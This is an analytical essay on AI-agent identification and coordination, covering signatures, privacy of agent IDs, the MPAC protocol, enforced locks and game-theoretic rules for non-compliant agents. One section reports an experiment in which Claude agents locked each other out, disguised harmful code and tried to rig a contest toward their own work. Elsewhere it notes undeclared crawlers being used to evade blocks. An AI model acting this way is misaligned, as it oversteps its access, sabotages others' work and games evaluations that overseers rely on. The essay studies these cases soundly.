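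Meunier and Major go further and write that a site that sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender". That is too strong, because a missing signature makes abuse more likely whenever honest agents sign more often than abusive ones. But it is sensible advice when adoption is low, because the difference is small. If only 10% of the honest agents in the example signed, the abusive share of unsigned requests would be 10.4%, compared with 10% if nobody signed.

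The calculation also assumes that abusive agents never sign, although their operators could register a domain and publish a key. If half of abusive agents and 90% of honest ones signed, the abusive share of unsigned agent requests would fall from 71% to 56%. About 12% of signed requests would then be abusive, so a shop that had stopped checking signed visitors for other evidence of abuse would be worse off.

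Websites try to tell people from software, for example by looking at how fast a visitor moves through pages. Suppose a shop's detector flags 80% of unsigned agents and mistakenly flags 5% of people. If 90% of honest agents sign their requests and no abusive ones do, about 58% of the flagged requests would be abusive. If the abusive agents disguised themselves well enough that the detector caught only 40% of them, that share would fall to 41%.

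Many sites detect far less than that. In a test reported in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026), 65.3% of 21,491 sites let all ten automated test visitors through. DataDome sells bot protection, so it has an interest in finding weak defences, but the result suggests that an unsigned agent can often pass unnoticed.

### Why separate channels make silence more informative

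An agent channel, a route into a service that only agents use, lets the service refuse unsigned requests without turning away people. If all 50 agent requests in the example went through one, the shop would know that every unsigned request there came from an agent, and 71% of those unsigned requests would be abusive. The shop could refuse them all, though it would also block 4 honest requests.

But abusive agents might avoid the channel if they could still use the ordinary pages. If 8 of the 10 moved to those pages, only 2 of the 6 unsigned requests left in the channel would be abusive (33%), along with 8 of the 58 requests on the ordinary pages (14%). A separate channel therefore works best when it offers something agents cannot get elsewhere, or when the service can keep them off its other pages.

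Lee describes Cloudflare's signed-agent category as a way for site owners to set separate traffic lanes. The category makes a signature more useful because site owners can apply one rule to all signed agents. Unsigned agents remain mixed in with people, however, so the category doesn't help site owners tell whether a visitor without a signature is an agent or a person.

Identifying people would have much the same effect as separating agents. Collins (2026) reports in *Keeping the internet authentic* that Cloudflare is working with browser makers on a protocol to verify legitimate access by both people and agents. Suppose 80% of the people in the example could prove they were human. That would leave 10 people, 4 honest agents and 10 abusive agents without proof of any kind, so 42% of the requests without proof would be abusive. The 10 people, who might simply have old browsers, would look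 much more suspicious than they do today.

### Whether silence will unravel

One line of economic reasoning suggests that honest agents will all identify themselves voluntarily. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may end up revealing it. Buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are of average quality for silent sellers. The best sellers therefore gain by proving their quality, which lowers the average among those still silent. The next best then do the same, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst sellers are left, with nothing to gain by disclosing.

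Suppose five agents' visits cost a shop an average of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cents respectively, through fraud or wasted stock. The shop gives better service to agents it expects to cost less. If all five are silent, it expects each to cost 2 cents, so the 0-cent and 1-cent agents gain by proving their costs. The average among the silent agents rises to 3 cents, so the 2-cent agent reveals its cost too. The average then rises to 3.5 cents, and the 3-cent agent does the same. Only the 4-cent agent is still silent, and the shop can infer exactly what it costs.

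Unravelling depends on the shop knowing that a silent visitor is an agent. If there are also 20 people who cost the shop nothing and never identify themselves, the average cost of a silent visitor is 0.4 cents. The 0-cent agent still gains a little by revealing itself, which raises the average to about 0.42 cents. The 1-cent agent is better off staying silent, because the shop treats it almost like a person. Unravelling therefore stops after one step, and four of the five agents never identify themselves.

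Disclosure may not start if the shop penalises agents for identifying themselves. Suppose the shop treats every identified agent as though it cost an extra cent. The 0-cent agent then does better by staying unidentified among the people, where the shop expects a cost of 0.4 cents, and no agent has a reason to identify itself.

In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, Comet risked being blocked if it was identifiable, however well it behaved. Staufer and colleagues note that Perplexity defends such agents on the grounds that they "work just like a human assistant". They also cite evidence from Cloudflare that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to get around blocks.

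Meta's agent, Muse, has met the same obstacle. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, states that Amazon deliberately blocked Muse from its retail site. Human verification prompts also stopped agents by accident, even on the site of Walmart, a Meta partner. Amazon signs the traffic of agents on its own AgentCore service, so a company that supports identification when it operates agents can still penalise it when they visit its shop.

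Unravelling also requires agents to prove what the shop cares about, which in the example is the cost of their visits. A Web Bot Auth signature proves only a link to a web address, and a new address has no record. An honest newcomer that signs may therefore look no better than an abusive operator that has just bought a domain. Certificates or a long history of good conduct could provide the missing evidence.

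Finally, unravelling requires shops to respond when an agent doesn't identify itself. Google's advice to treat signatures as a supplement to older checks gives websites little reason to penalise agents that don't sign. Several of the conditions for unravelling fail on ordinary web pages. They are most likely to hold in a marketplace that admits only agents, checks their records and treats the good ones better once it knows who they are.

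### Privacy and targeting

If every agent identified itself, some users would lose privacy that they have good reasons to want. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) mentions people managing a medical condition or looking for a new contract without telling their current clients. Ordinary browsing might show that someone visited several airlines' websites, whereas an agent's instructions could show that the person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and arrives in time for a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Flanagan is particularly concerned that identifiers will let different services link one person's activities.

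The privacy risk depends on whether an ID identifies an operator or a single person. A signature shared by all of an operator's agents doesn't distinguish one user from another, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person could be used for tracking. Somebody who runs an agent at home and signs from a personal domain shares that signature with no one, so widespread identification could push privacy-conscious users towards large operators.

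*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author as the agent infrastructure proposal, suggested much more detailed IDs. Each instance of an agent would have its own ID, which could include a record of past incidents.

The paper also lists objections to its own proposal. Even if an ID doesn't name the user, timestamps and incident reports could help outsiders identify them. Hackers or governments could obtain an operator's records of which account belongs to which ID. Services could rank users by the information attached to their agents and unfairly refuse some of them, for instance because a group's ordinary behaviour correlates with fraud.

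Chan and colleagues also expect users to be targeted through their agents' IDs. Companies could track an agent's ID across services, as they track people with cookies, and learn what the agent's user likes. They could then write prompts designed to make the agent recommend their products. Political groups could try to influence votes in the same way. If agents with IDs preferred to deal only with each other, users who disliked these risks might have little choice but to accept them.

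Part of the paper's answer is selective disclosure. For example, an operator could let a shop see an agent's safety certificate but reveal the user's identity only to public authorities. Chan and colleagues concede that recipients may pass the information on. They would also require IDs only where agents can have a large effect, such as when agents make big payments or contact people. Most browsing would then need no ID, although a record of someone's large payments is sensitive too.

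Chan and colleagues also recommend that services admit agents without IDs but limit the number of requests these agents can make. They touch only briefly on one advantage of this, which is that a service can hold everyone without an ID to the pace of a human visitor and so doesn't have to work out which of them are people. Few people would notice the limit, but it would slow agents considerably. It would be less effective against a fraud that needs only one request, or an operator that spreads its requests over many network addresses.

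When a shop cannot tell a large operator's customers apart and one of them abuses it, the shop may have to choose between tolerating the abuse and blocking them all. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Hashed User ID that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. This ID singles out one user again, so its effect on privacy depends on where else it appears. Sites that receive different IDs for the same user cannot simply match their records, but an ID that is the same on every site works much like a tracking cookie.

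*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a design that avoids naming even the agent's operator. An agent registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the agent meets a published policy, such as belonging to a registered company, and gives it an endorsement. At a new site, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has an endorsement from that anchor without revealing anything else. It then receives a credential that is good for a limited number of requests.

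The site can limit each agent's requests and give endorsed agents better access, but the credential doesn't reveal which agent is visiting or whether it has visited before. A site therefore couldn't use the credential to single out Perplexity's or Meta's agents from others with the same anchor. This would remove one of the penalties for disclosure, though the site could still refuse all agents.

Anonymity also removes some of the intended benefits of identification. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that sites could not use the credentials to block a particular agent or audit its behaviour, and that an abusive operator could collect many credentials if registration were cheap. Their proposal is at an early stage and has not had significant security analysis. The law firm's agent, which competed with the hospital's for the chairs without identifying itself to the shop, could use such a credential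 to show that it had passed an anchor's checks without naming the firm. But the shop still wouldn't know whom to contact if the order looked wrong.

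## Signalling intentions and resolving conflicts with agents that do neither

Even if both purchasing agents had proved who they worked for, they would still have claimed eighty chairs when only fifty were available. To resolve that conflict, the agents have to announce their plans and accept a decision about whose plan goes first. MPAC, the protocol for agents with different owners, specifies both steps in detail. Its main example is Alice's and Bob's coding agents, which both plan to edit the same two login files.

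### How MPAC handles a conflict

Every MPAC session has a coordinator, a program that receives the agents' messages and puts them in order. An agent joins by sending a greeting, and the coordinator rejects any other message from a sender that hasn't sent one.

Before an agent changes anything, it sends an intent message. Qian and colleagues specify that this message contains an objective, a scope, a priority and an expiry time. The scope lists the files or other resources that the agent will touch. The agent can also include the information it based its plan on, so that others can later see what it knew when it made the plan. The strictest type of session requires an intent message before any change, while the basic type only recommends one.

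The coordinator compares the scopes and sends a conflict report about the two login files before either agent starts editing. This method needs complete lists, and it misses indirect conflicts. If Bob's agent renames a function that Alice's agent is using in a different file, the two lists may not overlap.

Each agent marks the report as seen, accepted or disputed, and can give reasons. If the dispute continues, an agent can escalate it to an arbiter, a person or program with authority under the session's rules. The coordinator checks that the sender of a ruling has the authority to make it, so neither agent can appoint itself arbiter and rule in its own favour.

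If nobody rules on a dispute in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed files. The default limit in the reference software is 300 seconds, according to *mpac-protocol*, the software's page on PyPI, a public catalogue of Python software. During a freeze, the coordinator rejects all changes to those files and any new plan that concerns only them. It accepts a plan that also involves other files, but with a warning. The freeze stops agents from overwriting each other's work, but it also lets an agent hold up a rival by disputing the rival's plan.

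Each submitted change also includes a fingerprint of the file as it was when the agent read it. If another agent has changed the file since then, the coordinator rejects the submission as stale, and the submitting agent has to redo its work on the new version.

### What the evaluation measured

Qian and colleagues ran the login example with agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. Alice's agent argued that its security fix was urgent, and Bob's agent agreed to wait. When Bob's agent later submitted changes based on the old files, the coordinator rejected them, and the agent redid them on top of Alice's changes. The protocol also worked for three agents planning a family holiday, where the overlaps were in days and budget categories instead of files.

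In a speed test, three agents reviewed a change affecting three connected parts of a program. When the agents worked one after another, with people passing information between them, the review took 131.76 seconds. With MPAC it took 27.38 seconds. Time lost to waiting and rework fell from 68.65 to 3.02 seconds, while the agents' combined decision time fell only slightly, from 63.11 to 57.13 seconds.

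This was a single run, and it cannot show how much of the saving came from MPAC, because the agents worked in parallel only when they used the protocol. Three agents working in parallel without a protocol would probably also have finished sooner, perhaps with conflicting results, but the researchers did not test that.

All the agents in these runs used MPAC. The researchers also tried to break the rules in 66 tests, for example by sending messages without joining or by claiming an arbiter's role. The attacks they describe all target the coordinator, which an agent outside the protocol would never contact.

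### The same case with one agent outside the protocol

Suppose Bob's developer has never heard of MPAC and Bob's agent can write directly to the shared files. Alice's agent announces its plan, but the coordinator has no plan from Bob's agent to compare it with, so it reports no conflict. Both agents then edit the login files, as they would have without a protocol. Alice may even be worse off if she takes the lack of a conflict report to mean that nobody else is working on the files.

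A freeze can add to the damage because it stops only the agents that obey it. Suppose a third engineer, Carol, has an agent that uses MPAC and disputes Alice's plan. Nobody rules on the dispute within five minutes, so the coordinator freezes the files, and Alice's and Carol's agents stop. The freeze doesn't reach Bob's agent, which writes to one of the files.

If Bob changes the file without reporting it to the coordinator, it may take a while for anyone to notice. If the coordinator compares fingerprints with the last version reported to it, it will accept Alice's next change, which may wipe out Bob's. If it compares them with the actual file, it will reject Alice's change as stale, and somebody will at least find out that the file has changed.

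Neither of MPAC's two modes solves this problem. In the default mode of the reference software, agents change the files and then report what they did, so a rejection doesn't undo the change. In the other mode, agents wait for the coordinator's permission, but Bob's agent never asks for it.

The outcome therefore depends on whether Bob's agent can access the original files. The reference software loads a copy into the coordinator's memory, and the coordinator accepts changes only from agents that have joined. Bob's agent, which has not joined, cannot change that copy. If it has access to the originals, it can still edit them, which leaves two versions for somebody to reconcile.

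### Enforcement at the shared resource

A shared resource can enforce a rule on agents that haven't adopted the protocol. If the repository accepts writes only from the coordinator's account, Bob's agent gets an error when it tries to save its edit, even if it doesn't implement MPAC. Similarly, the shop can take forty chairs out of its available stock when it accepts the hospital agent's announcement, so the law firm's agent finds only ten for sale. The shop would have to limit such holds, perhaps by charging a deposit, or an agent could tie up all the stock by announcing orders it never places.

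A lock that agents merely agree to respect is much weaker. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had its agents claim tasks in a shared file and take a lock before updating it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or updated the file without taking it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor says elsewhere that more prompting did not help. One company ran all these agents, so a cooperative rule can fail even when no agent is hostile or uninformed.

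Cursor then let agents read freely but rejected a write if the shared state had changed since the agent last read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust, although the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) combines announcements with enforcement. Each coding agent declares what it will change and what it may need to change later. A separate program, the broker, carries out the writes and refuses any that the agent has not declared. Each new writer gets a higher number than the last, and the broker refuses writes that carry an old number, so an agent that has lost its turn cannot finish an outdated edit.

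Nikolaev tested Claim Plane on six pairs of coding tasks. When agents worked in parallel with no coordination control, two pairs passed their tests. All six passed under a strict version of Claim Plane, but it made the agents take turns every time. When agents took turns without Claim Plane, four pairs passed. A more flexible version let half the pairs start in parallel, and three of the six passed. Nikolaev considers the sample too small to compare the methods. The flexible version blocked two undeclared writes, so the enforcement worked on agents that strayed from their declared plans.

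The guarantee covers only writes that go through the broker. If an agent can write directly to the disk, Claim Plane can at best detect the change later and block the merge. Enforcement also requires someone to control the resource and keep the controlling system running. Under MPAC, adopters should stop making changes when the coordinator is down, but an outside agent with direct access can keep making them.

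Even when nobody can block a non-adopter, adopters may be able to inform it by announcing their intentions where it is likely to look. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes agents that write their intentions as comments in the code they are working on. An agent outside the protocol would see such a comment when it opened the file, but could ignore it.

### What agents gain from sharing their plans

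Enforcement can stop a conflicting write, but it does not make two plans fit together. *CooperBench* (2026) tested whether letting agents message each other does. Two agents each built a feature in their own copy of the same program, and the researchers then merged the results. When the agents shared a plan in the first turn, their edits conflicted in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% when they did not. But being able to send messages did not significantly raise the share of projects that worked, partly because the agents agreed on which lines to edit without agreeing on what the code should do.

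The researchers also examined 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, the main cause was that one agent ignored work its partner had announced. In 32%, it was that an agent did not do what it had promised. The tests used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer agents may do better. Still, an adopter that ignores an announcement can do as much damage as a non-adopter.

In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol, REP, in which agents share both their decisions and their sensitivities, meaning how those decisions would change if conditions changed. For example, a company in a supply chain might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, or 5 fewer if its suppliers' capacity improved.

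In every round, each agent sends its decision and sensitivities to its neighbours. REP combines the sensitivities an agent receives into a few quantities, such as a target stock level, which guide the agent's next decision. If the whole group has to agree on something, such as the time and price of a cinema trip, REP takes the median of the agents' values.

Chopra and colleagues report gains of 41–100% over agents that exchange only decisions and reasons, as they might over A2A. In a supply-chain game in which customer demand suddenly doubled, REP cut total costs by 41.8%, from $7,300 to $4,251. In the cinema task, 70–75% of agents agreed, compared with at most 35% without REP, which is probably the source of the 100% figure. The reported range excludes the game with the sharpest conflict of interest, a fishing game in which each company profits from overfishing. In that game, REP improved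 a sustainability index by only 25.2% and the health of the fish population by 28.9%. The results come from only three to five trials per set-up, with one small model, Claude 3 Haiku.

Chopra and colleagues tested only populations in which either all the agents used REP or none did, and they assumed that agents were cooperative. Their supply chain runs from a retailer through a wholesaler and a distributor to a manufacturer. If the wholesaler didn't use REP, the retailer would have nobody to exchange sensitivities with, and the distributor and manufacturer would lose their link to the retailer, which sees customer demand. In the fishing game, a non-adopter that could read the messages might learn that the others planned to hold back, and respond by sending out more boats.

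### When an announcement helps the announcer

The game of chicken shows when an agent gains by announcing its plan. In the original version, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. Here, two agents want to edit the same file, and each can proceed or wait. The payoffs come from *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which used them for a game with the same structure.

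| | Bob's agent waits | Bob's agent proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent waits | 3 each | Alice 1, Bob 5 |
| Alice's agent proceeds | Alice 5, Bob 1 | 0 each |

When two agents want to edit the same work, they ruin each other's edits if both proceed, while their owners can divide the work if both wait. Each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, but without communication neither knows what the other will do.

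Let *q* be the probability that Bob's agent proceeds. Alice's agent can expect 3 − 2*q* from waiting and 5 − 5*q* from proceeding. These are equal when *q* is 2/3. If both agents proceed with that probability, they collide in about 44% of encounters, and each earns an average of only 1.67.

Suppose Alice's agent announces that it will proceed. If Bob's agent believes this, it does best to wait, and Alice's agent gets 5. Alice's agent has no reason to do otherwise, because proceeding is its best move when Bob's agent waits.

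But Alice's agent would want Bob's to believe the announcement even if it secretly planned to wait, because it would then get 3 instead of 1. This makes the announcement weak evidence of what it will do. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and isn't bound by them. Cheap talk can still work to some extent between people, since Farrell and Rabin found signs that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie.

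If two agents announce at the same moment that they will proceed, the conflict remains. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested a similar problem with five agents around a table and a fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both of the forks beside it to eat, so if each takes one, they deadlock and nobody can eat. Without messages, agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs. One round of messages before each move barely helped (86.7%). Three rounds let the agents react to each other's plans, and they never deadlocked in 20 runs, although they did what they had announced only 76.2% of the time. A rule about which fork to take first also prevented deadlock, but all five agents had been given it, so the test does not show how many agents could break the rule without causing deadlock.

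An announcement doesn't help if the other agent cannot receive it. Alice's agent then has to guess what Bob's agent will do, and if it expects Bob's agent to proceed, it should wait and accept a payoff of 1. Bob's agent then gets 5 because nobody can persuade it to wait, which makes being unreachable an advantage in this game.

A silent agent has an even greater advantage if it reads other agents' messages. If Alice's agent announces that it will wait, Bob's silent agent can safely proceed. Bob's agent can also ignore an announcement that Alice's agent will proceed, if it knows that the protocol obliges Alice's agent to back down in a conflict.

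A binding commitment makes an announcement believable. Jason Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* gives the example of a driver who removes the steering wheel and so can no longer swerve, which makes swerving the other driver's best choice. Collins notes that the commitment must be visible and irreversible. If Bob's agent doesn't see the commitment, both agents may proceed and get 0. The same happens if both commit at once.

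Agents can also commit to a procedure, such as obeying a coin toss, but this works only if both adopt it. Each then gets 5 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 3, and they never collide. A lock enforced by the repository works without Bob's agent adopting anything. If both agents try to proceed, the repository accepts one edit and rejects the other, so one agent gets 5 and the other gets about 1, or less if it wasted work on the rejected edit.

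### Three agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents shared a codebase without an agreed protocol or a neutral lock. Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to convert a Python program, each to a different language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. The program was on a shared machine, and the copies had enough control over the machine to lock each other out. The researchers observed the agents for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

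The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut the others out by force or the conflict was never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done.

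Agents that ended their conflicts had to improvise a protocol. In many cases they explained the conflict in shared files or in notes attached to their code, removed their hostile programs and asked a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, they agreed to compare the versions' performance and keep the best one. One agent, which was converting the program to Rust, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The agents whose versions lost then gave up the tasks their users had set.

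An agreed protocol could have helped. Intent messages would have shown the agents that their instructions conflicted before they mistook each other for saboteurs, and a rule about who decides could have kept an agent with a stake in the outcome from designing the contest. But messages alone could not have made the three tasks compatible, so somebody with authority over all three would still have had to choose between them. Administrator rights made the situation worse because the agents could use the machine's access controls against each other.

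The experiment had no comparison group with a protocol, so it doesn't measure how much one would have helped. It also provides little evidence about agents from different developers, since three copies of one model may understand each other more easily or be more likely to escalate in the same way.

### Choosing a fallback rule

When the other party doesn't answer, an adopter can yield, proceed, slow down or ask a human.

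| Fallback rule | Main cost | How another agent can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Lost opportunities, and a standoff if everyone yields | By always proceeding |
| Proceed | Collisions | By provoking a collision that hurts the adopter more |
| Slow down | Delay and repeated checks | By staying active so that the adopter keeps waiting |
| Ask a human | Staff time and a longer delay | By causing so many conflicts that people stop examining them |

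Yielding makes sense when a collision would do serious harm. With the payoffs above, Alice's agent should wait if it estimates that the silent agent is more than 67% likely to proceed. If a collision had a payoff of -10 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to about 15%.

A rule of always yielding to non-adopters rewards them. Suppose that an agent scores 5 if it proceeds while the other yields, 1 if it yields, and 0 if both proceed. Non-adopters always proceed, and adopters yield to them but take turns with each other, so each adopter in such a pair averages 3. If agents meet at random and the adoption share is *p*, adopters average 1 + 2*p* and non-adopters average 5*p*. Non-adopters do better once more than a third of agents have adopted the protocol. At *p* = 0.9, they average 4.5 and adopters only 2.8. Adoption could therefore stall at about a third, where everyone averages 1.67, although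 everyone would average 3 under full adoption.

If adopters always proceed against silent agents, non-adopters get 0 in every encounter, and agents always do better by adopting. However, early adopters bear much of the loss, averaging 0.3 at *p* = 0.1, compared with 1.2 if they yielded. Proceeding does much less harm where the resource rejects the second write, because a collision then wastes some work but does not destroy a file.

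An adopter might slow down by waiting for a random time, checking the file again and making a small change first. This gives it a chance to notice a silent agent's activity, but too much waiting can stop work altogether. Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of runs even when the agents moved one at a time, and linked this to the model waiting too often.

Agents that don't slow down can overwhelm a shared system. In another Anthropic experiment, agents competing for places in a job queue sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent that slowed down would have lost its place in that queue, so having the queue limit each agent's requests would work better than asking agents to slow down.

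Asking a human is most useful when a mistake would be hard to reverse and there is time for an answer. A purchasing agent can often wait ten minutes, but two aircraft on a collision course need a fallback that their crews can carry out at once. A person can also find out things the agents cannot, such as whether the law firm really needs its chairs this week. To limit the number of questions, an adopter should settle small conflicts itself and ask only about those with serious consequences.

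A sensible rule could combine these responses. If a file has an enforced version check, an agent can usually proceed and redo its work if the check rejects it. Before a large payment or a deletion, the agent should slow down and then ask its owner. It can yield when little is at stake, but should limit how often it yields to the same silent agent, if it can recognise that agent. The shop could sell the law firm's agent the ten unreserved chairs immediately and ask an employee what to do about the other thirty.

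## How many agents must follow a rule for it to hold

A fallback rule specifies how one adopter should handle one silent agent. Other rules protect everyone who shares a space. If the robots in a warehouse are all supposed to keep to the right, for example, a single robot on the left can endanger the rest. The number of rule-breakers a group can withstand depends on the rule, who breaks it and how the others respond.

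### Rules that replace negotiation

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a building shared by about 100 mobile robots, each with its own programmer. A single programmer could plan all the movements together, but would have to start again whenever somebody added a robot. The robots could instead negotiate each time two of them were about to collide, but in a busy building they might have to negotiate at every step. The paper proposes a compromise called a social law, which is a restriction on behaviour that every programmer builds in beforehand. For example, if every robot keeps to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without having to send messages.

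A law that prevents collisions can still make trips much longer than necessary. The simplest law sends all the robots round one loop that passes through every square of a grid. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but on a ten-by-ten grid a robot may need 99 moves to reach the square just behind it. A better law lays a network of one-way streets over the grid and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. It works only if the robots can sense their immediate neighbours and the grid is large relative to the number of robots. A trip as long as one side of the grid then takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. Under either law, the robots are safe only if all the programmers obey it.

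In *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026) give a small example with two robots on a two-by-two grid. One starts in the top left corner and the other in the bottom right, and each has to reach the other's corner. Each can travel clockwise or counterclockwise. If both go through the top right corner, they collide. A law that allows only clockwise moves sends the first robot through the top right and the second through the bottom left, so both arrive safely. Each robot can plan its route knowing only that the other obeys the law.

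### Counting the agents that can break a rule

If the second robot goes anticlockwise, the effect on the first is the same whether the second robot's programmer ignored the law or never heard of it. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, count both cases as non-compliance and define how much non-compliance a rule can withstand. A rule is *k*-robust if it achieves its purpose whenever at least *k* agents comply, whichever agents they are, and cannot guarantee that purpose when fewer do. A rule's resilience is the largest number of agents that can break it, whichever they are, without defeating its purpose. In a group of *n* agents, a *k*-robust rule has a resilience of *n* − *k*.

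The clockwise rule is 2-robust and has a resilience of 0, because either robot can cause a collision by itself. A robot that ignores the rule might happen to go clockwise anyway, but the definition requires a guarantee.

Rules about sharing can be more resilient. Suppose four agents share three computers, each agent needs one from time to time, and the booking system stops anyone from taking two. The rule is that an agent returns its computer after using it. If two agents keep theirs for good, the other two can still take turns with the third. If three agents keep theirs, the fourth never gets one. This rule is also 2-robust, but with four agents its resilience is 2.

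### When it matters who breaks the rule

Ågotnes and colleagues also give an example in which counting the agents that follow the rule is misleading. Four agents share one printer, two scanners and three computers. Agent A needs the printer and a computer, B the printer and a scanner, C a scanner and a computer, and D only a scanner. The rule is that an agent that has everything it needs must return it all on its next turn.

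If A breaks the rule, it can keep the only printer, and B can never finish its work. B can do the same to A. Either C or D can break the rule alone without harm, because the other can share the remaining scanner with B. If both break it, they can hold both scanners, and B is stuck again. The rule therefore works when A, B and at least one of C and D comply. Its resilience is 0, because A or B alone can defeat it.

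If each agent complies independently with probability *p*, the chance that a rule achieves its purpose differs widely between the three examples.

| Probability of compliance | Clockwise rule, two robots | Three computers, four agents | Printer, scanners and computers, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 35% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 69% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 99.6% | 80% |

In the printer example, a designer who could persuade only two agents to follow the rule should choose A and B. If the other two then complied half the time, the rule would work 75% of the time, compared with 25% if the designer had chosen C and D. Ågotnes and colleagues call agents whose compliance is crucial "lynchpins". A protocol can also create lynchpins. MPAC's coordinator is one, because nobody receives conflict reports if the coordinator stops following the protocol.

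Resilience also depends on which agents are in the group. If A leaves, nobody competes with B for the printer, and the rule still works if any one of the remaining three agents breaks it. The same rule's resilience rises from 0 to 1.

Finding the agents that a rule depends on is hard in a large system. Ågotnes and colleagues proved that calculating a rule's resilience belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. Testing each possible group of rule-breakers soon becomes slow, since 30 agents can form 142,506 groups of five. Engineers who know their system can sometimes write down the condition for the rule to hold directly. In one of the paper's examples, a plant will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works.

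### Rules in an uncertain environment

Even if every agent obeys a rule, it may not fully protect them when their actions can go wrong. Fernandez and colleagues measure this protection with α-robustness. They first calculate *E*, the benefit an agent could expect if it planned as though the others followed some default behaviour, such as standing still. They then let every agent follow a plan that is best on that assumption, and find the combination of these plans that is worst for each agent. If every agent can still expect at least a fraction α of its own *E*, the environment is α-robust, and each agent can count on that expected benefit even if it plans as if it were alone.

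The tests used grids two squares wide and of varying length. When moves always succeeded, two robots that had to swap corners had low robustness (α) without a rule, because each had several equally good routes and some combinations led to a collision. A clockwise rule that also fixed where the robots could cross to the other row raised α to 1. When a robot could slip into the wrong square, α fell below 1 in every set-up.

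In a second version, slow moves never went wrong but cost twice as much as fast ones. Requiring every robot to move slowly as well as clockwise brought α back to 1. This extra rule left the robots better off on short grids but worse off on long ones, where the cost of moving slowly outweighed the added safety. A designer should therefore compare α × *E* rather than α alone. A cautious rule with α = 1 and *E* = 40 guarantees 40, while a looser rule with α = 0.7 and *E* = 80 guarantees 56.

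Both measures are needed, because α-robustness covers only how well a rule works when every agent follows it. The clockwise rule has a perfect α of 1 when moves always succeed, but its resilience is 0, which means that one non-adopter is enough to remove the guarantee.

### Using some agents to punish others

A designer who cannot make a rule resilient can try to make breaking it unprofitable. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes a hypothetical warehouse where robots from several companies borrow tools and must return them to their places. The rule works well until a new designer builds a robot that saves time by not returning tools. The warehouse's designer controls only some of the robots, and programs these to punish any robot that breaks the rule.

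Their numerical example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, but both do worse if both break it than if both follow it. Applied to the warehouse, the game has these payoffs.

| | Robot B returns tools | Robot B keeps tools |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A returns tools | 2 each | A −10, B 10 |
| Robot A keeps tools | A 10, B −10 | −5 each |

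When both robots obey, each gets 2. A robot that breaks the rule against an obedient partner gets 10, a gain of 8. A punisher also breaks the rule when it meets a known rule-breaker, which leaves the offender with −5, a loss of 7 compared with obeying. If the gain is *G*, the loss is *L* and robots meet at random, obeying is better when the share of punishers among the other robots exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). Here that share is 8/15, or about 53%. If a robot meets 15 others, at least nine must be punishers for obeying to be the better choice. With only five, it would average 5 by breaking the rule, compared with 2 by obeying.

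In this example, the designer therefore has to control a majority of the robots. A minority is enough only if an offender loses more from the punishment than it gains from the offence. If the punishers could reduce an offender's payoff to −40, the loss would be 42 and the required share would fall to 16%, or three robots out of 15. However, the moves available in this game allow a punisher to guarantee nothing worse than −5. The warehouse operator, as a gatekeeper, might be able to shut an offender out altogether.

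The choice of rule also affects how many punishers are necessary. Brafman and Tennenholtz changed the payoff for mutual obedience from 2 to 0, which makes two rules produce the same total. Under the first, both robots hold back and get 0. Under the second, one robot gains 10 and the other loses 10, and since each robot is equally likely to be in either role, both average 0 over time. By their formula, punishers must make up more than two-thirds of the other robots under the first rule, but only more than one-third under the second. The second rule needs fewer because the robot whose turn it is to gain 10 already gets the highest payoff and has no reason to cheat.

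These results depend on punishers observing or hearing about every violation. If they recognised an offender only 80% of the time and otherwise treated it as an obedient robot, two-thirds of the other robots would have to be punishers to deter violations, given the original payoffs. Below a recognition rate of about 53%, deterrence would fail even if all the others were punishers. This kind of enforcement also requires some way to identify individual robots, or punishers will punish innocent ones.

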